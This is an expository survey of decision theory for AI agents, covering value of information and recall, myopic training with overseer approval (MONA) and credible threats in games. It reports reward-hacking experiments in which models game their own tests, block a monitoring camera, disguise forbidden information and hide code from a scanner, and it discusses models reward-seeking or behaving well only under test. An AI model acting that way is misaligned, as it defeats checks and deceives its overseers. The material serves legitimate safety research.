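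If tasks share variables, the agent might use what it learns from one as a shortcut in another. To prevent this, van Merwijk and colleagues make a separate copy of each variable for each role it has, and delete the arrows that no task needs. They prove that if an observation has value in this altered graph, it can have value in the original. They then solve the tasks backwards from the last decision, where the agent has to copy what it sees to get the maximum score. Given that it will, it also has to copy at the decision before, and so on back to D, where it has to copy X and can do so only by observing it. This argument relies on solubility, because it requires finding the best rule at each later decision before considering the earlier ones.

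The theorem leaves out the value of remembering one's own past decisions. Suppose an agent picks a number twice and gets 1 point if the numbers match. The procedure keeps the link from the first choice to the second, but the link is worthless because the agent can plan to pick 1 both times.

Remembering a choice is valuable when the choice reflects something the agent can no longer see. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a coin toss that the agent sees only at its first decision and has to name at its second. If the agent remembers its first choice, it can choose the coin's value at the first decision and repeat it at the second, which always succeeds. Without that memory, it succeeds half the time. The first choice in effect records the coin's value for the second decision, so this graph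 is not soluble either.

### Agents that forget

Developers may want an AI agent to forget, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons, privacy and testing. People may share health information with a medical system that looks for blood donors only if it deletes the records of those it rejects. Developers often test agents in simulations, and an agent that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test. To prevent this, the agent must forget whether it has already been through a simulation. A team whose members cannot communicate poses the same mathematical problem, because it is equivalent to a single agent that forgets at each decision what it knew at the others.

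For graphs that are not soluble, the theory is incomplete. Carey and colleagues prove that every observation in a graph can have positive value if three conditions hold throughout:

- Every decision is upstream of the utility.
- Every observation is d-connected to the utility, given the decision and whatever else the agent observes there.
- Every observation has a path to the utility that stays open even if one knows all the other decisions and everything else the agent observes at them.

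The result covers remembered decisions as well as chance variables. To prove it, Carey and colleagues had to stop earlier choices from passing on information that would make later observations unnecessary. Suppose the agent needs to combine two clues to work out a hidden bit. If it sees both clues at an earlier decision, it can work out the bit then and signal it through its choice, so it no longer needs either clue later. They prevent this by making the hidden variable larger and giving the earlier decision fewer options. If the agent has to report both a bit and its number, but the earlier choice can carry only one bit, the agent still has to observe the number directly.

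This remedy does not work for every graph. In one that Carey and colleagues could not resolve, the agent makes two further decisions along the way and can use them together to encode the missing observation, making the choices equal if the bit is 0 and different if it is 1. When the agent later sees both choices, it recovers the bit without doing worse at its other tasks, so the observation has no value. Carey and colleagues have found neither probabilities and utilities that make the observation valuable on this graph nor a proof that none exist. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a test in 2020 that can rule out value in some graphs that are not soluble, but it is not known whether the test is complete.

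Forgetting can also change what an optimal policy looks like. An absentminded agent cannot tell whether it has faced the same decision before. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent comes to three identical decisions in a row and can continue or exit at each. Exiting at the third pays 10, continuing all the way pays 1, and exiting earlier pays 0. An agent that can count exits at the third and gets 10. An absentminded agent must follow the same rule each time. If it continues with probability p, its expected utility is

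p³ + 10p²(1 − p)

The agent gets 1 if it always continues and 0 if it always exits. Its best policy is to continue with probability 20/27, or about 74%, which yields about 1.83. An agent with full memory never needs to randomise when it acts alone, but this agent can only do better than 1 by randomising.

### How much memory and information are worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the agent's utility with perfect recall divided by its utility without it. An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it observed and did. In the example above, the value of recall is 10/1.83, or about 5.5.

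The ratio has no upper limit. In one example, an agent has to choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half. If its memory is wiped after each round, it can do no better than toss a coin every time, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For ten rounds this is 1 in 1,024, whereas an agent that can count the rounds always succeeds. In another example, the agent sees one of n symbols, chosen at random, and has to name it twice. If it forgets the symbol after naming it once, its chance of success is 1/n, compared with 1 if it remembers.

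An optimal agent that acts alone can gain from perfect recall only if it is absentminded or chance affects what happens, the two cases these examples illustrate. Otherwise, the agent can plan all its actions in advance and doesn't need to remember them, as when it picks the same number twice.

As with a single decision, more memory or information never hurts a lone agent that finds its best policy. But Berker and colleagues show that memory can hurt an agent that settles for a policy it cannot improve by changing its rule at any single decision. Suppose a first step leads to a good outcome only if the agent then makes a good second choice, but its current rule is to make a bad one. The agent avoids the first step because the bad choice would follow, and it has no reason to correct that choice because it never reaches it. In their example, perfect recall makes this trap possible and can reduce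 utility from 1 to almost 0.

The problem matters in practice because finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all cases. It is as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems and found that Gurobi, a leading commercial program that guarantees the best solution if it finishes, failed on all but tiny ones. They therefore look for policies that the agent cannot improve by deviating once. Regret matching, a family of methods previously used mostly for games such as poker, often found such policies orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and the policies were at least as good.

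*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) considers how much a piece of information could be worth when the payoffs are not known in advance. A developer may face this problem when deciding what a system can remember before knowing all its uses. The measure is again a ratio of utilities, now under whichever non-negative payoffs make it largest. The paper's example is a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose the buyer gets 1 for buying a good car or declining a bad one, and 0 otherwise. A buyer who cannot tell them apart succeeds half the time and one who inspects the car always succeeds, so the ratio is 2, which is the largest that any non-negative payoffs can produce.

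In general, the ratio depends on how many of the better-informed agent's successes are incompatible without the information. Each of that agent's policies defines a graph. Its points are the outcomes the agent can reach under the policy, and a line joins two outcomes if they require different actions in situations that the less informed agent cannot tell apart. The graph's fractional chromatic number is the largest total weight the outcomes can have if no set of outcomes without a line between them weighs more than 1 in total. The value of the information is the highest such number over all the informed agent's policies.

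The value of recall can be a fraction, although the value of learning everything the agent does not know is always a whole number if the agent forgets nothing. Suppose there are five equally likely cases arranged in a circle, and the agent learns which case it is in and then forgets. For each pair of neighbouring cases, it faces a decision where it can no longer tell the two apart but needs to act differently in each. With recall, the agent can succeed in all five cases. Without recall, it cannot succeed in both cases of any neighbouring pair, so it succeeds in at most two of the five, and the value of recall is 5/2.

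Calculating these values is hard. Deciding whether the value of perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. The same question about recall is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder still, and even a rough approximation is NP-hard. The value of perfect information is easier to calculate if the agent never confuses more than a few situations with one another. By contrast, Nilsson and Lauritzen's removal procedure is fast even on large diagrams. In a soluble diagram, a developer can therefore quickly find out whether an observation could matter, but may not be able to calculate how much it matters.

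### When information hurts its holder

In a game, a better-informed agent can lose more from its opponent's caution than it gains from the information. Suppose a hider puts a coin in the left or right hand, or refuses to play, and a guesser picks a hand. Each cell gives the hider's payoff first.

| | Guess left | Guess right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide left** | −1, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **Hide right** | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |
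| **Refuse** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the guesser cannot see the coin, the only equilibrium is for both to choose a hand at random. The hider gets 0.5 on average, which is better than refusing, and the guesser gets 1.5. If the hider knows that the guesser can see the coin, it refuses to play, because the guesser would always be right and the hider would lose 1. Both then get 0. The guesser would be better off if it could commit to not looking.

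A little information can still help the guesser. Suppose the guesser sees the coin with probability r, and the hider knows r but not whether it happened this time. The guesser is then right with probability (1 + r)/2, so the hider expects (1 − 3r)/2 from playing and will play as long as r is at most one third. As r rises from 0 to one third, the guesser's expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. Above one third, the hider refuses to play and the guesser gets 0. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) reports a similar threshold in a game where one player can buy a chance of seeing the other's move. Small amounts of information help the buyer, but when more is cheaply available, the opponent chooses a safe option more often.

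Seeing an opponent's move can also hurt a player, because it lets the opponent go first. In chicken, a driver who sees that the other has irrevocably chosen to go straight does best to swerve, for a payoff of −1. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that almost every game can be changed slightly so that a player has more information and a lower payoff. The result assumes that any change to the game is allowed.

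In some other games, information helps everyone. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002), in *Positive Value of Information in Games*, consider games where, once the players have the information, one combination of payoffs is best for all of them. They show that some equilibrium gives the players these payoffs and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. This applies to team members who share a goal, but not to the hider and the guesser.

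Memory can hurt for the same reason as other information. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a free trial before it handles a customer's money. Suppose the bot gets 2 if it is honest throughout, 3 if it is honest in the trial and then steals the money, and 0 if it cheats in the trial, which ends the deal. If it cannot remember whether the trial is over, it has to follow the same rule both times. If it cheats with probability q, it expects

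(1 − q)(3q + 2(1 − q)) = 2 − q − q²

This is highest at q = 0, so the forgetful bot is honest and the customer can trust it. A bot that remembers would be honest in the trial and then steal. The customer would foresee this and walk away, so the bot would get nothing. Berker and colleagues prove that in games like this, giving one player perfect recall can eliminate almost all of both players' gains.

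An agent may therefore want to forget, provided that others can be sure it has. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies this to the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. If the buyer sends an AI agent that will forget what it saw unless it buys, the seller can safely show it everything. A person cannot prove that they have forgotten something, and an ordinary program could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun propose running the agent in secure hardware that lets outsiders verify which code is running and that the code deletes its secrets afterwards. They acknowledge that such hardware can still be attacked. Researchers have extracted secrets from it by measuring how long its operations take.

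## Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

When the fitness app gives advice every morning rather than once, it may have an incentive to control how active its user is. A developer who prefers the incentives of the one-decision app could train the app to choose each morning's advice only for its effect on that day's fitness. Researchers call an agent myopic if its objective at each step counts only that step's reward. But many useful tasks require planning ahead, so the developer of a myopic agent needs some other source of foresight.

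### Three horizons

Reinforcement learning usually runs in episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as a game of chess or a coding assignment, and consists of steps numbered up to T. Write rⱼ for the reward at step j. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the action that maximises

E[rᵢ + δrᵢ₊₁ + δ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + δᵀ⁻ⁱr_T]

Myopic optimisation aims for the action that maximises

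E[rᵢ]

which is the same formula with the discount factor δ set to 0.

Suppose a recommender can show a calm post, which brings 3 clicks today and 3 tomorrow, or a post that hooks the user, which brings 2 clicks today and 6 tomorrow. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the calm post is worth 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 and the other is worth 2 + 5.4 = 7.4. An agent trained in the ordinary way therefore hooks the user, while a myopic one shows the calm post. But if the second post brought 4 clicks today, the myopic agent would show it too, and the user would get hooked as a side effect.

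Both formulas stop at the end of the episode, but an agent's influence continues past it. A recommender may start its next episode with users whose tastes it has already changed, and what a model does in one episode affects how training changes it for the next. An agent's horizon can therefore be a single step, the whole episode, or something longer. Myopic optimisation is meant to produce a single-step horizon, and ordinary reinforcement learning an episode-long one. Neither is meant to produce a longer horizon, though an agent may acquire one anyway.

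### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent myopically and leaving the foresight to an overseer. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and its developers work at Google DeepMind. At each step, the overseer predicts how useful the agent's action will be for the rest of the task and adds this prediction to the reward. The agent then maximises

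E[rᵢ + fᵢ]

where fᵢ is the overseer's approval of the action at step i. A fitness app trained this way might get a reward for today's fitness plus a dietitian's judgement of how today's advice will affect the coming month. It could learn to carry out a long plan, but only if the dietitian saw the point of each step.

The aim is to prevent a kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action is enough, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows a bad strategy that needs at least two steps to get the high reward. This is often harder to notice, because each step may look harmless and an early step can disable the check on a later one.

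Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show which incentives MONA removes. Each action aᵢ produces a state sᵢ, which affects both the reward at that step and the next state. There is thus a path from the action to every later reward:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

In ordinary reinforcement learning, all these rewards count as utilities, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward from step i onwards. With MONA, only rᵢ and fᵢ count as utilities when the agent chooses aᵢ. No later state can affect either of them, so the agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward.

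The agent can still have an incentive to control the current state, the current reward and the approval. For example, it could gain by persuading a human overseer that a useless action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to catch. They also note that Everitt and colleagues' recommender, which is rewarded only for predicted clicks, is a special case of MONA without the ordinary reward.

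### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to solve Python problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers measured how good the programs really were by running them on better tests that the model had not seen. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected how the model explored and learned.

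Both training methods used the same scores, and the score for the tests served as the overseer's approval. Unlike MONA, ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the program's later score.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was cheating. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct, the program passed them all, and leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, or 0.016 points. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher average scores on the measure used in training, but MONA's programs did better on the unseen tests. Models trained with MONA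 also tried cheating during training, but easy tests earned them no extra reward, so they did not learn to cheat.

The other experiment has longer episodes but uses a toy world, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers want it to push in only one box, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera and then getting both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no points by itself, but it makes the second point possible. Cheating earns at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, even if it takes all 50 steps, while the intended solution always earns less than 1.

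The researchers set the approval to how valuable each situation would be to an agent that solves the task as intended. They then varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimised. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did well without cheating. The agent could also look further ahead without cheating when the hack was more complicated because blocking the camera took more boxes.

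To test whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack, the researchers used it to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. This agent unlearned the hack about as quickly as a new agent learned the task, which supports the explanation that MONA works by changing the agent's incentives.

In the camera experiment, the researchers computed the approval from the intended solution, which gave MONA an advantage. MONA also worked with much cruder approval in the test-writing experiment, but those episodes had only two steps. Neither experiment shows how MONA would do on a long task with an overseer who is often wrong.

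### When approval depends on results

An overseer could judge actions more accurately by waiting to see how they turn out. But approval would then depend on an action's later effects, so the agent could again gain by preparing a later hack. In an experiment with loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass on forbidden information in disguise. MONA prevented this, but the problem returned when approval came from having a fixed model finish the task and scoring the outcome. The agent had no reason to cooperate with its later self, since the fixed model took the later steps, but it could still gain by steering that model.

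Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts the result if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts the result if the agent finished the task | Still rules out plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
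| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, predicts the result | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| The overseer finishes the task, usually in a simulation, and observes the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unwittingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Allows any hack that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

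They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one. If the overseer is a learned model, results can still influence its judgments through its training data, as Kenton and colleagues found with predicted clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that short-sighted training does not have to reduce performance. If the approval is exactly the total future reward an optimal agent would get from the next state onwards, an agent trained with MONA is also optimal. If the approval is instead the future reward a human expert would get, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can pick a better action than the expert would.

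MONA needs an overseer who predicts how well an action serves the designer's actual purpose. In the camera world, an agent earns the most official points by cheating, so an overseer who accurately predicted those points would approve of blocking the camera, and MONA would teach the agent to cheat.

Overseers for real systems will often be learned models. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test such overseers in the camera world. According to the data released with the original experiment, the agent trained in the ordinary way cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the calculated approval with the difference between the estimates of two learned classifiers, one for the probability of intended behaviour and the other for the probability of cheating.

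In Heath's best run with a learned overseer, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. Heath acknowledges that longer training could improve performance or bring the cheating back.

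### The costs of short sight

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good plan if the overseer cannot see why it is good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Rejecting such a move in Go would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But if the reward is flawed, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and the overseer cannot tell which.

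Hacks that take a single step also remain possible. In the test-writing experiment, the model could have written, without any preparation, a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Developers can limit such hacks by making each step short enough to evaluate well. But a very capable agent might be able to do serious harm in one short step, and nobody knows how short a step would have to be to prevent this.

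Developers could also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and more likely to find multi-step hacks, but not always. In a three-step example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91 because the path that is best over two steps ends badly. An agent with a short horizon can also find a multi-step hack by accident. If the first part of the hack is rewarded immediately, the agent may do it for that reward and then be close enough to the larger reward to pursue it.

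In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought that developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward, and that the loss of performance was not worth it. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. In one of their examples, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware. If a scanner penalises malicious code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent earns no extra approval for compressing the code unless the overseer sees some use in doing so.

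A more basic objection is that short-sighted training can still produce a far-sighted policy. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a model trained myopically might still learn to plan. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. If a model already has long-term goals from earlier training, MONA discourages it from giving up immediate reward for them. But if two actions earn the same reward now, MONA favors neither, so the model can choose the one that helps it later.

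### Incentives that stay hidden

Training can also reward foresight that the stated objective does not include. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this can happen. It defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance. The incentive is revealed if the agent would learn the behaviour given ample capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. For example, a recommender can improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, so an incentive to do this is present. The incentive stays hidden if the recommender's training never accounts for how recommendations change the audience.

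They tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that each round was in effect a separate episode and a truly myopic agent would defect. Agents trained with a standard learning algorithm defected.

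The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Although each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, an agent that had been cooperating for a while was benefiting from its own earlier moves when population-based training compared it with the others, so it was more likely to be copied.

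Cooperation sometimes emerged even when the outer process compared agents after every round, so that its horizon was no longer than theirs. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so tends to earn a higher reward. The same correlation can mislead a Q-learner without any outer process. Because it usually repeats its last action, it mostly receives a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

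In a simulated news service, population-based training made a recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each agent to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another agent would benefit from whatever it had set up. This mostly restored defection in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work in the news simulation. A developer therefore cannot tell from the discount factor alone how far-sighted an agent will be. A company that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month could produce the same effect as population-based training.

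### What training teaches models to seek

Modern language models may recognise that they are in training and form beliefs about what their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs guide its behaviour. Such a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or because approval helps with some other goal, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later (instrumental reward-seeking).

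Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers can have very different time horizons. A terminal reward-seeker may care only about the current episode or part of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that seek reward on the episode from models that seek a high return on a single action. An instrumental reward-seeker that wants to avoid modification cares about what happens after the episode. It has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect its goal.

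To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other these preferences are swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows the share of cases in which it broke the promise.

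| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader's preferences on coding style, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader came to matter more during this run. But the method cannot distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, so it does not show how far ahead the model was looking. Researchers would also have to vary what the model believes will happen after the episode to find that out.

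The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

One possible reason for such differences is the variety of the training. Trying to please the grader can work in many environments, whereas a specific habit may work in only a few. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

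Training may do little to limit a model's time horizon. A model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being modified can behave identically in training and get the same reward. Training then does not favor the first, short-sighted model, even though the reward formula counts nothing after the episode ends.

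## When threats, promises and plans are credible

An agent that looks ahead has to predict future choices, including its own. Threats, promises and plans are about such choices, and they are credible if whoever made them would want to carry them out when the time came.

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that is not credible. Policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only its own policy. If a threat works, the situation in which it would be carried out never arises, so dropping the threat would not change its maker's payoff. The policies can therefore meet the definition even if the player would not carry out its threat.

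### A threat that its maker would not carry out

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two warehouse robots. Robot 1 fulfils orders and can move fast or slowly. Robot 2 keeps the warehouse in order and decides whether to patrol after seeing how fast Robot 1 moves.

- Robot 1 gets 5 for a fast order and 2 for a slow one. When it moves fast, it breaks something one time in three, which costs it 3.
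- Robot 2 gets 6 if nothing is broken at the end. A patrol costs it 1 and repairs any damage, but half the time it blocks Robot 1, which halves Robot 1's expected payoff.

The table gives the expected payoffs, with Robot 1's first.

| | Robot 2 patrols | Robot 2 does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 moves fast** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Robot 1 moves slowly** | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Suppose Robot 2's policy is to patrol no matter what Robot 1 does. Robot 1 then does best to move fast, which gets it 2 instead of 1. If Robot 1 moves fast, Robot 2 does best to patrol, which gets it 5 instead of 4. Neither can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if Robot 1 moved slowly, Robot 2 would get 5 by patrolling and 6 by not patrolling, so its threat to patrol after a slow move is not credible.

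This threat doesn't help Robot 2, which would prefer Robot 1 to move slowly. Other empty threats would help the agent making them if the other agent believed them. In the game of chicken, suppose one driver moves first and the other announces that they will go straight no matter what. If the first driver believes this and swerves, the first gets −1 and the second gets 1. These strategies also form a Nash equilibrium. But if the first driver goes straight, the second gets −1 by swerving or −10 by crashing, and so would swerve. The first driver can therefore ignore the threat.

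### Backward induction

Backward induction finds policies without empty threats. It applies the method for soluble diagrams to several agents, starting with the last decision and finding the best action in every situation that could arise there. For the robots, it runs as follows:

1. After a fast move, Robot 2 patrols, because 5 is more than 4.
2. After a slow move, Robot 2 does not patrol, because 6 is more than 5.
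3. Robot 1 therefore gets 2 from moving fast and 2 from moving slowly, so it may do either.

A subgame is a part of a game that one can analyse as its own game. The robots' game has one subgame after a fast move and another after a slow move. In 1965, Reinhard Selten introduced the subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of policies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. Always patrolling fails this test in the subgame after a slow move.

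The tie in step 3 breaks if Robot 2 sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it fails to patrol after a fast move with probability ε and patrols after a slow move with probability ε′. Robot 1 then expects 2 + 2ε from moving fast and 2 − ε′ from moving slowly, so it moves fast. An equilibrium that survives some pattern of arbitrarily small mistakes is called trembling hand perfect. In this game, the only such equilibrium is for Robot 1 to move fast and Robot 2 to patrol only after a fast move.

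The robots then behave as they did in the equilibrium with the empty threat. The two equilibria differ only in what Robot 2 would do after a slow move. Someone who only watched the robots at work could not tell which policy Robot 2 had. They would have to test how it responds to a slow move, which does not normally happen.

Backward induction assumes that everyone will choose optimally later, whatever they have done so far. This can be a strong assumption in a long game. If a player makes a move that backward induction rules out, the others have some reason to doubt that this player will choose optimally from then on.

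### What a diagram shows that a game tree hides

Game theorists usually draw games with several steps as trees, where every possible sequence of events is a separate branch. A multi-agent influence diagram instead has one node per variable, as in the single-agent case, and assigns each decision and utility to an agent. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) compares the two with an example about hiring. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A company wants to hire hard workers. Its hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not how hard-working they are, and decides whether to offer a job.

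The hiring decision is a single node in the diagram, but it appears at four separate points in the tree, and the analyst has to mark which of them the system cannot tell apart. In the diagram, the missing arrow from temperament to the hiring decision means the system does not observe temperament. The missing arrow from the degree to the company's utility means the company does not value degrees for their own sake. In the tree, the reader can learn this second fact only by comparing the payoffs at the ends of the branches.

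To find subgames in a diagram, one asks which rules and probabilities an agent needs to know to choose well at a decision. The test is the one for solubility, applied to every other variable and not only to the agent's own earlier decisions. A part of the diagram can stand on its own if it contains:

- every variable whose rule or probabilities matter at one of its decisions
- every variable on a directed path between two of its members

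Fixing the values of the variables outside this part gives a subgame.

In the hiring example, the system's best choice depends on the worker's rule, because a degree is a sign of hard work only if hard workers are more likely to get one. The worker's best choice also depends on the system's rule, so no subgame smaller than the whole game contains either decision.

Now suppose the company cares only about whether the worker has a degree. The tree keeps its shape and still has no smaller subgame, because any branch that starts after the worker's temperament is settled separates points that the system cannot tell apart. But in the diagram, the worker's rule no longer matters to the system once it has seen whether the worker has a degree, so the hiring decision is now a subgame of its own. Hammond and colleagues point out that a diagram can therefore rule out more empty threats than the tree.

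For example, suppose a job is worth 5 to the worker and a degree costs 1 or 2, depending on the worker's temperament. The company gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring anyone else, and gets 0 by rejecting an applicant. If the system rejects everyone, nobody gets a degree, and if nobody gets a degree, the system does best to reject everyone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it also counts as subgame perfect in the tree. But if a graduate did apply, the company would forgo a gain of 3 by rejecting them. The diagram shows this, which rules out the equilibrium and leaves the one in which the system hires graduates and everyone gets a degree.

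An agent in a game has sufficient recall if its own decisions meet the condition for solubility. If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium, and backward induction finds one. If any agent lacks sufficient recall, the game may have no subgame perfect equilibrium.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) proves that a game may have no Nash equilibrium if agents randomise separately at each decision. Suppose an absentminded agent has to name heads or tails twice. It loses if its two answers differ or if its opponent guesses the answer. Randomising is never its best policy, because the answers may then differ. But if it always gives the same answer, the opponent will guess it, and the agent will then want to switch.

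### Checking one change at a time

Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices in a row, and each can depend on the ones before. Its policy has to cover 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, far too many to compare one by one. Under the one-shot deviation principle, checking 1,023 single changes is enough to tell whether the agent could do better with another policy. If it cannot gain in any situation by changing its action once and then returning to its policy, it cannot gain from any longer series of changes either.

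Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, states the result for games in which everyone observes past actions. If no player can gain from a single change in any situation, the policies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. The proof for a game with finitely many steps works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that no single change pays but that some longer series of changes does.
2. Take the last change in the series. The agent follows its original policy afterwards, so this is a single change, and by assumption it does not pay.
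3. Undo it. The agent does at least as well as before, and the series is now shorter.
4. Repeat until one change is left. This change would still have to pay, which contradicts the assumption.

In a game that never ends, there may be no last change. The principle then also requires that the distant future matter very little, which discounting ensures if payoffs are bounded. Suppose each round's payoff is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Everything after the first 44 rounds is then worth less than 0.1 in total. If an endless series of changes gains 0.1, making only the changes in the first 44 rounds must still gain something, and the proof above applies to those changes.

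Lecture notes from NYU give an example where this condition fails. An agent chooses a or b at every step forever. It gets a payoff of 1 if it chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If its policy is always to choose b, changing its choice at one step, or at any finite number of steps, doesn't help. But always choosing a would give it 1.

David Blackwell first formulated the principle in 1965 for a lone decision-maker. It also applies to games because each player faces a one-person problem once the other players' policies are fixed. It is one of the few results about single decisions that extend almost unchanged to long sequences, but it has two more conditions.

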